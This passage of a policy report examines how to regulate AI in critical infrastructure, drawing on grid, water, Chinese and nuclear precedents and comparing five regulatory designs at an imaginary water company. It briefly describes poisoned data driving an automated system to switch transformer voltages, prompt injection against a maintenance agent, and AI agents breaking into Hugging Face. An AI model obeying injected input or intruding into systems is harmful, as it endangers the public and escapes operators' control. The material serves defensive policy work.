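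The gap is growing as the grid moves to smaller generators. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) acknowledges that most of the operational technology running the grid is now outside the upper two impact tiers. In March, FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) tightened the rules for low-impact sites because a coordinated attack on many of them could have a large combined effect.

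Regional bodies audit the operators for NERC, and FERC leads some audits. Fines can reach $1 million a day for each violation, according to the research firm Info-Tech. In 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) says most of the audited operators' protections met the standards, though some possible violations and security risks remained. The 2026 audit results were much the same.

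### Security or paperwork?

A passed audit shows that an operator followed the standards, which is not quite the same as being secure. RTO Insider (2026) reports that speakers at an industry workshop made this point about CIP. It also says that NERC received only one report of a qualifying cyber incident for 2025. That could mean that the grid is well protected, that few incidents qualify, or that operators don't notice them.

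NERC itself has trouble measuring the benefit, which is disappointing after 18 years of binding standards. For its roadmap, it scored each risk by likelihood, impact and the strength of existing protections. It often lacked objective data on how well the industry had put those protections into practice, so it relied on expert judgement for the scores.

NERC's roadmap contains fairly good evidence that operators do what a rule specifically demands and often leave out what it recommends. The best of this evidence concerns multi-factor authentication, which asks for something more than a password. Operators have to use it when staff connect remotely to high- and medium-impact systems, and NERC says they have put it in place there. For low-impact systems the standards only suggest it, and in many cases nobody has installed it. NERC didn't set out to compare the two groups of systems, which also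 differ in other ways, such as age and budget. The comparison doesn't show how many attacks the extra check has stopped.

The standards also change slowly, which can make operators less secure. NERC began a project in 2016 to adapt them to virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several separate virtual computers. FERC approved the 11 revised standards in March 2026, long after the technique had become routine in offices. The standards have still not been adapted to cloud services. NERC counts "regulatory lag" among the grid's security risks, and gives a hypothetical example in which a utility cancels a cloud-based security tool because it is waiting for guidance, and an intruder then goes undetected for over 200 days. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed second, more flexible set of standards for cloud and other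 outside services.

### AI in the grid's control rooms

The CIP standards mostly predate generative AI and contain no rules for or against it, as Energy Central points out. An operator may therefore use AI in a control room if it meets the ordinary requirements, such as those on access and changes.

In the 2026 audits, FERC's staff found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the standards protect. Operators generally had the tools under control but were inconsistent in how they managed the tools' access to systems and information, according to Ampyx Cyber. The auditors could raise this under an existing access-control standard, so they didn't need a rule about AI.

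Existing rules on changes fit AI less well. For each important system, an operator has to keep a baseline record of details such as software versions, open network ports and patches, and check any change against it. If a power company's control-room assistant uses a model in a vendor's data centre, the vendor can replace the model without altering anything in that record. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that the change may never trigger the operator's approval process. The assistant could then start giving different advice during a storm.

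NERC's roadmap lists attacks on AI tools as a risk. In its example, poisoned data makes an automatic system repeatedly switch the voltage settings of several transformers until the operator has to cut off customers. But none of its recommendations is specifically about AI. Slides from Texas RE (2026), one of the regional bodies, show that the industry ranked these attacks 18th among the risks in NERC's survey. The survey closed in July 2025, a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so the industry might rank attacks on AI tools higher now.

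### The American water rule that lasted seven months

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a cheaper approach for waterworks. American states already inspect public water systems every few years, including their wells, pumps and treatment. In March 2023 the EPA told the states that these inspections also had to cover the cyber security of operational technology. If an inspector found a significant weakness, the state would have to make the waterworks correct it.

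The EPA did this in a memorandum that interpreted existing regulations, without the usual public consultation for a new rule. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged it in court, and AWWA and an association of rural waterworks joined them. They argued that the EPA had exceeded its powers and would burden small systems with costs they couldn't afford. They also doubted that the states' inspectors, who mostly know about sanitation, could judge computer security. In July a federal appeals court suspended the memorandum while it considered the case, and in October the EPA withdrew it.

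The requirement had hardly begun, so its failure is little evidence of whether such inspections would have worked. But the weaknesses they were meant to find were real. In November 2023, a month after the withdrawal, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controllers they were attacking at the time often still had the manufacturer's default password, 1111. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept running.

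A 2018 law requires waterworks serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the EPA that they have done so. Most American waterworks are too small for the law to cover. In May 2024, the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated the law. Some had never changed default passwords, the same kind of mistake that attackers exploited in water systems in at least 12 states. In November 2024, the agency's inspector general reported that an external scan of 1,062 drinking water systems had found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, which serve about 27 million people.

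AWWA didn't oppose all binding rules, and has supported a body modelled on NERC, in which the industry would write water security standards for the EPA to approve. In 2024 a member of Congress introduced a bill to create one. People who know how waterworks run would write the standards, which would have a firmer legal basis but could also be as slow to change as the grid's.

### China's approval of purchases

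Since 2020, China has required infrastructure operators to consider whether network products or services could affect national security before buying them. If they could, the operator must apply to a government office for a review. An ordinary review takes two to three months, and a disputed one can take much longer. An operator that uses a product without the required approval can be fined up to ten times the product's price.

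The reviewers consider whether someone could use the product to control or disrupt the infrastructure, and whether its supply is reliable, including whether politics, diplomacy or trade could interrupt it. Western rules on AI security have largely neglected the risk of such interruptions, though the American order of June 2026 caused one for Anthropic's customers.

In the best-known case, Chinese authorities opened a review of products from Micron, an American memory chip maker, in March 2023 without waiting for an operator to apply. In May they announced that the products had "relatively serious" security problems and that infrastructure operators should stop buying them. Micron estimated that the decision put at risk about half of its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong, equal to a low double-digit percentage of its total revenue.

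The authorities published no technical details, so outsiders can't tell what the problems were, or whether there were any. Many observers saw the decision as retaliation for US export controls on advanced chips, introduced seven months earlier. If the aim was to reduce dependence on an American vendor, the rule worked quickly and with little burden on the government. It didn't help Micron or anyone else build a safer chip, because the reviewers described no flaws for vendors to fix.

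Approval before purchase has an advantage, since refusing a product is much cheaper than removing it from a network years later. It suits memory chips, which stay the same after delivery, better than hosted AI models, which might change several times during the review.

### Britain's review of its own rules

A general duty on AI would most resemble the British regulations of 2018, which the new Bill amends. They don't list specific measures, and regulators can impose fines of up to £17 million. When the government reviewed the regulations in 2020, it thought it was too early to judge their long-term effect. In 2022 it reviewed them again and found that just over half of operators had updated or strengthened their policies and processes since the regulations began.

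That is a modest result after four years. Some of the others may already have had good policies, so the result doesn't mean that nearly half ignored the law. But a stronger policy doesn't necessarily improve security, since an operator could rewrite its rules on remote access and leave the old passwords in place. The government concluded that the regulations had helped but that operators hadn't improved fast enough, which is part of its case for the new Bill.

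### What to expect from a rule on AI

A duty to use "secure AI" would probably have a similar effect to the 2018 regulations, with many operators improving their policies and fewer changing their systems. A duty to have a second login check or remove a particular vendor's equipment is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. If a law required the imaginary water company to show that it can dose its water for a day without the AI model, an inspector could watch it do so.

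A rule on AI would also cost less now than later. Much of the cost of the Huawei rules came from replacing equipment operators had already installed, and BT's last difficulties were with its oldest services. AI is still rare in operational technology, so a rule introduced soon would mostly affect future purchases.

Size thresholds would again be a problem, because exempting small waterworks would leave uncovered an AI agent that many of them share, much as the grid's tiers miss ten wind farms run from one control room. But if small operators are included, the EPA's experience suggests that they, or states acting for them, will fight a duty that comes without money or expert help, and may win if its legal basis is weak.

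The biggest difference between AI and ordinary technology is what an inspector can learn by examining it. The Huawei inspectors at Banbury found it hard to prove that the code they inspected was the code in use, but they could read it and point to the faulty lines. When an operator runs an AI model itself, comparing hashes confirms which file is installed, but nobody can find the model's faults by reading its weights. A British centre for AI models could still help operators by attacking the models and reporting what it found. It would have less evidence than the Huawei inspectors had, and even they could give only limited assurance.

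Models also change much faster than rules do. The grid's standards took ten years to accommodate virtualisation, long enough for many generations of language models. A rule that described today's models or attacks in detail would soon be out of date, but a limit on what an AI system can do to a pump would still make sense because the pump will be much the same.

AI should be easier to regulate than telephone equipment in one respect, because it can be removed faster. Removing Huawei from 5G means sending engineers to thousands of masts, and the government allowed more than seven years for it. The water company could disconnect its maintenance agent in an afternoon and have a replacement tested within weeks or months. A regulator could therefore set much shorter deadlines for withdrawing a dangerous model, as long as the company still had planners who could do the agent's work in the meantime.

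## Forms a requirement could take, and what each would cost

Any security rule costs somebody money, so a government imposing one on AI has to explain why operators and vendors wouldn't secure their systems without one. The British government explained this for ordinary computer systems when it introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and most of its explanation also applies to AI. There are good arguments against compulsion too, but they are stronger against some kinds of rule than others.

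### Why operators may spend too little on security

DSIT describes five market failures in the Bill's impact assessment, which are reasons firms acting in their own interest provide too little security. For infrastructure, the most important is that operators don't pay the full cost of an outage. Suppose an attack on the water company would cost society £10 million, including £1 million for the company itself. A protection that costs £200,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 5% to 1%. On average it would save society £400,000 a year but the company only £40,000, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. Taxpayers may bear part of the cost of an attack that the company doesn't. SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025) cites an official estimate that one attack on critical national infrastructure could temporarily add more than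 £30 billion to government borrowing.

DSIT also classes secure networks as partly a public good, because firms that spend nothing on them still benefit. Two more of the market failures it identifies concern information. Operators often don't know their own risks, and they know even less about their suppliers' security. If one vendor spends heavily on protecting its maintenance agent against prompt injection and a cheaper rival only claims to have protected its own, the water company can't easily tell the difference and may buy the cheaper agent. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC's chief technology officer, had already warned about this gap between vendors and buyers.

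The last market failure is poor co-ordination. If 50 water companies each sensibly choose the best-known agent, a single flaw could disrupt all 50. MITRE gives the example of dozens of industries using the same flawed foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others build products. No company has a reason to buy a worse agent for the sake of variety.

DSIT argues that voluntary measures haven't worked. In a 2025 survey, 72% of British businesses called cyber security a high priority, but only 49% had done anything in the past year to identify their risks. That survey covers businesses of every kind, and DSIT was arguing for its own Bill. MITRE, writing about American infrastructure specifically, concluded in 2023 that a decade of voluntary adoption had failed to produce a common minimum of security there. It also concluded that sectors with a history of security regulation, such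 as electricity, had made the most progress. Those sectors may also have had more money, which could explain part of their progress.

### Arguments against compulsion

The most serious objection is that nobody agrees how to test whether an AI system is secure. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) write in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. They also think that testing alone can't give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe. They suggest relying instead on conventional equipment that limits the AI's output, and an inspector can test that equipment. The objection therefore applies to a duty to prove that a model is secure, but not to a duty to limit what it can do.

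A requirement can also produce paperwork instead of security. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard, warns that meeting a set of AI principles doesn't guarantee a safe or secure system. Earlier mandates suggest that lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring specific measures that an inspector can watch in operation.

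Small operators would find compliance hardest, because much of the cost doesn't depend on size. If assessing an agent costs £50,000, that is 2.5 pence per customer for a company with two million customers, but £25 for one with 2,000. Crichton and colleagues reported that differences in resources between operators strongly affect how they manage AI risk, and their workshop's report recommends that operators share staff and vet products together. If 25 waterworks with 2,000 customers each shared one £50,000 assessment of an agent they all use, the cost would fall to £1 per customer, though each would still have to check the agent's connections to its own systems.

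There aren't enough skilled people either. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports that the skills needed to judge a contractor's AI product are limited even in the nuclear industry. One participant in Crichton and colleagues' workshop called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another. Operators could easily comply with a law that made them name a responsible person, but the law couldn't create expertise. An inspector needs much less expertise to check that a plant keeps running when someone switches off the AI than to evaluate the model.

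A strict rule would also deprive operators of some useful AI, including the defensive tools that the White House wants them to adopt. ONR's report includes estimates that AI could save the nuclear industry about £20 million per new power station by inspecting welds, and more than £400 million by sorting radioactive waste. These figures come from an industry that wants to use the technology, and operators would lose only the savings from uses the rule forbids or delays. Safety is a stronger argument against a strict rule. The three regulators give the example of AI taking over hazardous work inside a glove box, a sealed box for handling radioactive material. The AI might damage the box, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose it spares workers. A rule that didn't account for the dangers of the existing method could make people less safe.

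### A ban on AI without certification

The strictest design would allow operators to use only AI that an approved assessor has certified. This would suit the dosing model, which is a fixed file with three inputs, but would work poorly for a hosted language model, which the developer may change the day after certification. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) says that assuring a system that keeps learning while in use is probably infeasible in most cases. A certificate would therefore have to cover one fixed version.

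Each certification would also have to be for one particular use. The three regulators describe a vision model that watches for fire in an ordinary building, and warn against moving it to a room of safety equipment without considering how conditions there differ. For the same reason, a vendor couldn't certify its dosing model once and sell it to every waterworks.

A rule requiring certification would ban agents that read outsiders' e-mails and have wide powers to act on them, because no assessor could honestly certify one. Vendors would pay for the assessments and pass the cost on to their customers. Small vendors would have fewer customers to spread it over, so they might leave the market, and more operators would then depend on the same few models.

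### Duties scaled to the harm a failure could do

MITRE's proposal would spare most AI from strict duties. It adapts a 2013 executive order under which the American government identified companies where a cyber incident could be catastrophic. The government would work through four steps:

1. Identify the sectors that depend on AI.
2. List the functions that AI performs in each.
3. Keep only the functions whose disruption could do unacceptable harm.
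4. Decide which hardware, software or services need protection to prevent that harm.

MITRE found that listing companies, as the government did in 2013, was quick but didn't identify where in a company to improve security. It suggests defining the threshold of harm by measures such as lives lost or economic damage. It admits that any number is somewhat arbitrary and proposes matching it to thresholds the government already uses. But the government doesn't publish those thresholds, so companies couldn't tell whether they had to comply.

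Suppose the threshold for the strict duties is a failure that could leave 10,000 people without safe water. The duties would cover the dosing model, but not the assistant as long as staff check any of its answers that affect safety. They would cover the agent only if it can change orders for safety-critical pumps. The water company could therefore avoid the duties for the agent by blocking it from changing those orders, which is what a regulator would want.

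Adelard would also consider how easily someone would notice a failure. A dose of 200 milligrams per litre is obviously wrong, but a dose that stays slightly too high for months looks plausible, so a model that can fail in the second way needs more scrutiny.

A threshold applied to each operator separately would miss many small waterworks that use the same agent. To address this, MITRE proposes paying special attention to widely used foundation models and cataloguing the models that infrastructure relies on. No government has such a catalogue, and compiling one would mean asking every operator and many of their vendors which models they use.

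### Nuclear power and permission for each use

Nuclear operators already have to justify what they do in a safety case. British law sets the goal and leaves the method to the operator, which must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The operator has to compare an AI system with the alternatives, so even a fairly safe system may be unacceptable if a simpler device would do the job more safely at a similar cost.

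In their 2024 paper, the three regulators classify uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the AI is. Where a failure would do little harm, operators may have more flexibility. Where it could do serious harm but people can check the output before acting on it, the operator needs a robust check. Where nobody has time to check, the AI has to work properly, or a more robust system has to contain its failures. Some failures may have consequences so severe that using AI would be very hard to justify. The paper isn't formal guidance, and one country's approval of a use doesn't bind the others.

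One of their examples resembles the water company's agent. An AI system analyses maintenance data from a reactor's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then has more unplanned shutdowns, which shut down the reactor and put unnecessary demands on its safety systems. Someone who looked only at the AI's immediate task would probably have classed it as harmless.

When ONR set out its position in April 2024, no operator in Britain's civil nuclear sector had used AI for a critical safety or security function. American operators also began with uses where a failure would do little harm. *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (World Nuclear News, 2024) describes a document search tool said to be the first generative AI installed at an American nuclear plant.

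ONR has since examined more ambitious uses in a "sandbox", where regulators and companies discuss a proposed system before anyone applies to use it. From September 2025 to March 2026 it considered AI that inspects X-ray images of welds and AI that characterises or sorts nuclear waste. The participants drafted mock safety cases based on three claims: the operator has defined the requirements well enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them.

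For the welds, one model would look for defects and another would judge which need action. A human radiographer would check only a sample of the models' decisions. The target is the industry's existing standard, a 90% probability of detecting a serious defect, shown with 95% confidence. Even with no misses, a test would need at least 29 defective welds to show this, because a system that detects exactly 90% would pass a smaller test too often by luck. ONR notes that real defects are scarce because manufacturing quality is high, so the developers may need artificial examples. Even a system that meets the target could miss one serious defect in ten, so the plant would still need other layers of protection.

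The waste-sorting model finds about 80% of the items it should, whereas the existing manual process puts no items in the wrong category. The developers want to sort faster while still making no such errors, and have added a conventional radiation detector. But according to ONR's description, the detector checks the items the AI picks out, so it wouldn't necessarily catch an item the AI had missed.

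ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with existing nuclear regulation. A separate team would still have to assess any real application, so this finding isn't approval. Adelard, in research ONR commissioned, is more cautious about critical uses. It thinks the industry is still early in the first of three phases, and expects it will be three to ten years before operators can justify AI in control rooms.

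This approach is expensive. The sandbox received £261,028 in public funding (ONR, 2025), or about £130,000 for each of the two types of use. At that rate, examining 1,000 uses would cost £130 million, nearly as much as the government expects the entire Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cost in a year. Later cases might be cheaper because regulators could reuse what they had learned, but deciding whether to permit a use takes more work than discussing it. Nuclear regulation also already has a reputation for delay. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticises the "paralysing effects of fragmented and duplicative oversight".

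### Liability for harm

A government could instead let operators use any AI and hold whoever caused harm liable for it. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation and argued that liability works well when firms understand their risks better than the government does, and badly when they couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

All of these conditions apply to the water company. It knows its plant better than any regulator. But if the small firm that sells the agent has £1 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, even if the agent causes £10 million of harm. Customers who fall ill may never learn that the dose was wrong, and near misses don't lead to lawsuits. If the company can pass the cost of damages on through water bills, customers will pay for their own compensation.

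Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers might insist on fallbacks. But insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time, so they would want to exclude flaws in widely shared models.

### A service that can run without the AI

Another form of requirement would allow any AI if the operator can show that the service runs safely without it for a set period. Inspectors could apply the same test to future models.

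At the water company, the planners could do the agent's work by hand one day a month, which would take each planner involved 12 working days a year. The company would also have to maintain the dosing model's backup controller. The required period should be at least as long as it takes to replace the AI.

This rule has two weaknesses. First, it protects against losing the AI, but not against what the AI does before someone switches it off, so the operator also needs fixed limits on the AI's actions. Second, some future services may have no manual alternative. For example, control room staff could not co-ordinate hundreds of thousands of home batteries by hand, so an operator that used AI to do this would have to pay for a second automatic system.

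### The five designs at the water company

The table assumes that the dosing model sets the pump directly, with a monitor and a backup controller, and that the agent changes orders without anyone's approval.

| Design | Dosing model | Assistant | Maintenance agent | Evidence required | Who pays first | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban without certification | Allowed if certified for this plant | Allowed if certified | Banned | An assessor's tests of one version in one use | Vendor | Attacks the assessor didn't try; fewer vendors |
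| Duties scaled to harm | Allowed, with strict duties | Allowed, with basic duties | Allowed, with strict duties unless blocked from safety-critical orders | An assessment of possible harm, and tests of the limits | Operator, plus vendors of widely shared models | Misjudged harm; small failures at many companies |
| Safety case for each use | Allowed if the regulator accepts the case | Allowed, with a short case | Not allowed until a person approves safety-critical changes | A reasoned case, reviewed after each significant change | Operator, including the regulator's fees | Mistakes that both the company and the regulator miss |
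| Liability | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | None beforehand; logs and expert witnesses afterwards | Whoever the court holds liable, or their insurer | Harm comes first, and the firm may be unable to pay |
| Service must run without AI | Allowed if the backup works | Allowed if staff can use the manuals | Allowed if planners can take over | A regular test with the AI switched off | Operator | Harm done before anyone switches the AI off |

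A government could combine these designs, for example by requiring a fallback for every AI system that can interrupt the service, and a safety case only for the few whose failure could injure people. The regulator would then read a safety case for the dosing model but not for the assistant.

### Who should carry the duty

Under nuclear regulation, the operator remains legally accountable even when a contractor supplies the AI. This gives the operator a reason to ask hard questions, but the contractor may not answer them. ONR expects disputes over intellectual property when operators ask vendors for evidence about AI components or training data. A small waterworks has little chance of getting such evidence if even the owner of a nuclear site can't be sure of it.

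A law could require vendors that sell to infrastructure operators to supply test results, disclose known weaknesses and give notice of changes. Putting these duties on vendors would also cost less than putting them on operators. If a vendor runs a £200,000 programme of attacks on an agent once for 500 waterworks, the cost is £400 per waterworks. If each waterworks has to repeat the programme, the total is £100 million.

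The operator would have to remain responsible for permissions, limits and fallbacks, because these depend on the plant. If the water company fine-tunes a model itself, it should take on the vendor's testing duties for whatever it has changed.

### Systems already installed

A new rule could exempt existing systems, cover them immediately or give operators time to comply. A permanent exemption would have the same drawbacks as the EU's exemption, which could last for decades. If a system's vendor has closed and nobody else can supply the missing evidence, immediate coverage could force the operator to switch the system off even though it works well.

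The deadline could therefore vary with the duty. Operators could list their AI systems within months. They could limit permissions and test a fallback within a year or two, since neither task needs much help from the vendor. Evidence about how the vendor built and trained the model could wait until the operator replaces or retrains it, subject to a final deadline.

ONR wants operators to assess what each change could affect and repeat only the relevant tests, which would help with retraining. If the water company retrained its dosing model on data from a new river, it would have to test the doses again, but if it changed the layout of the control-room screen, it would only have to check that staff can still read it correctly. ONR also suggests starting with strict controls on an unfamiliar system and relaxing them as evidence builds up. An installed system with five years of good records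 could then keep running under lighter controls than a new one, provided someone had checked its output throughout.
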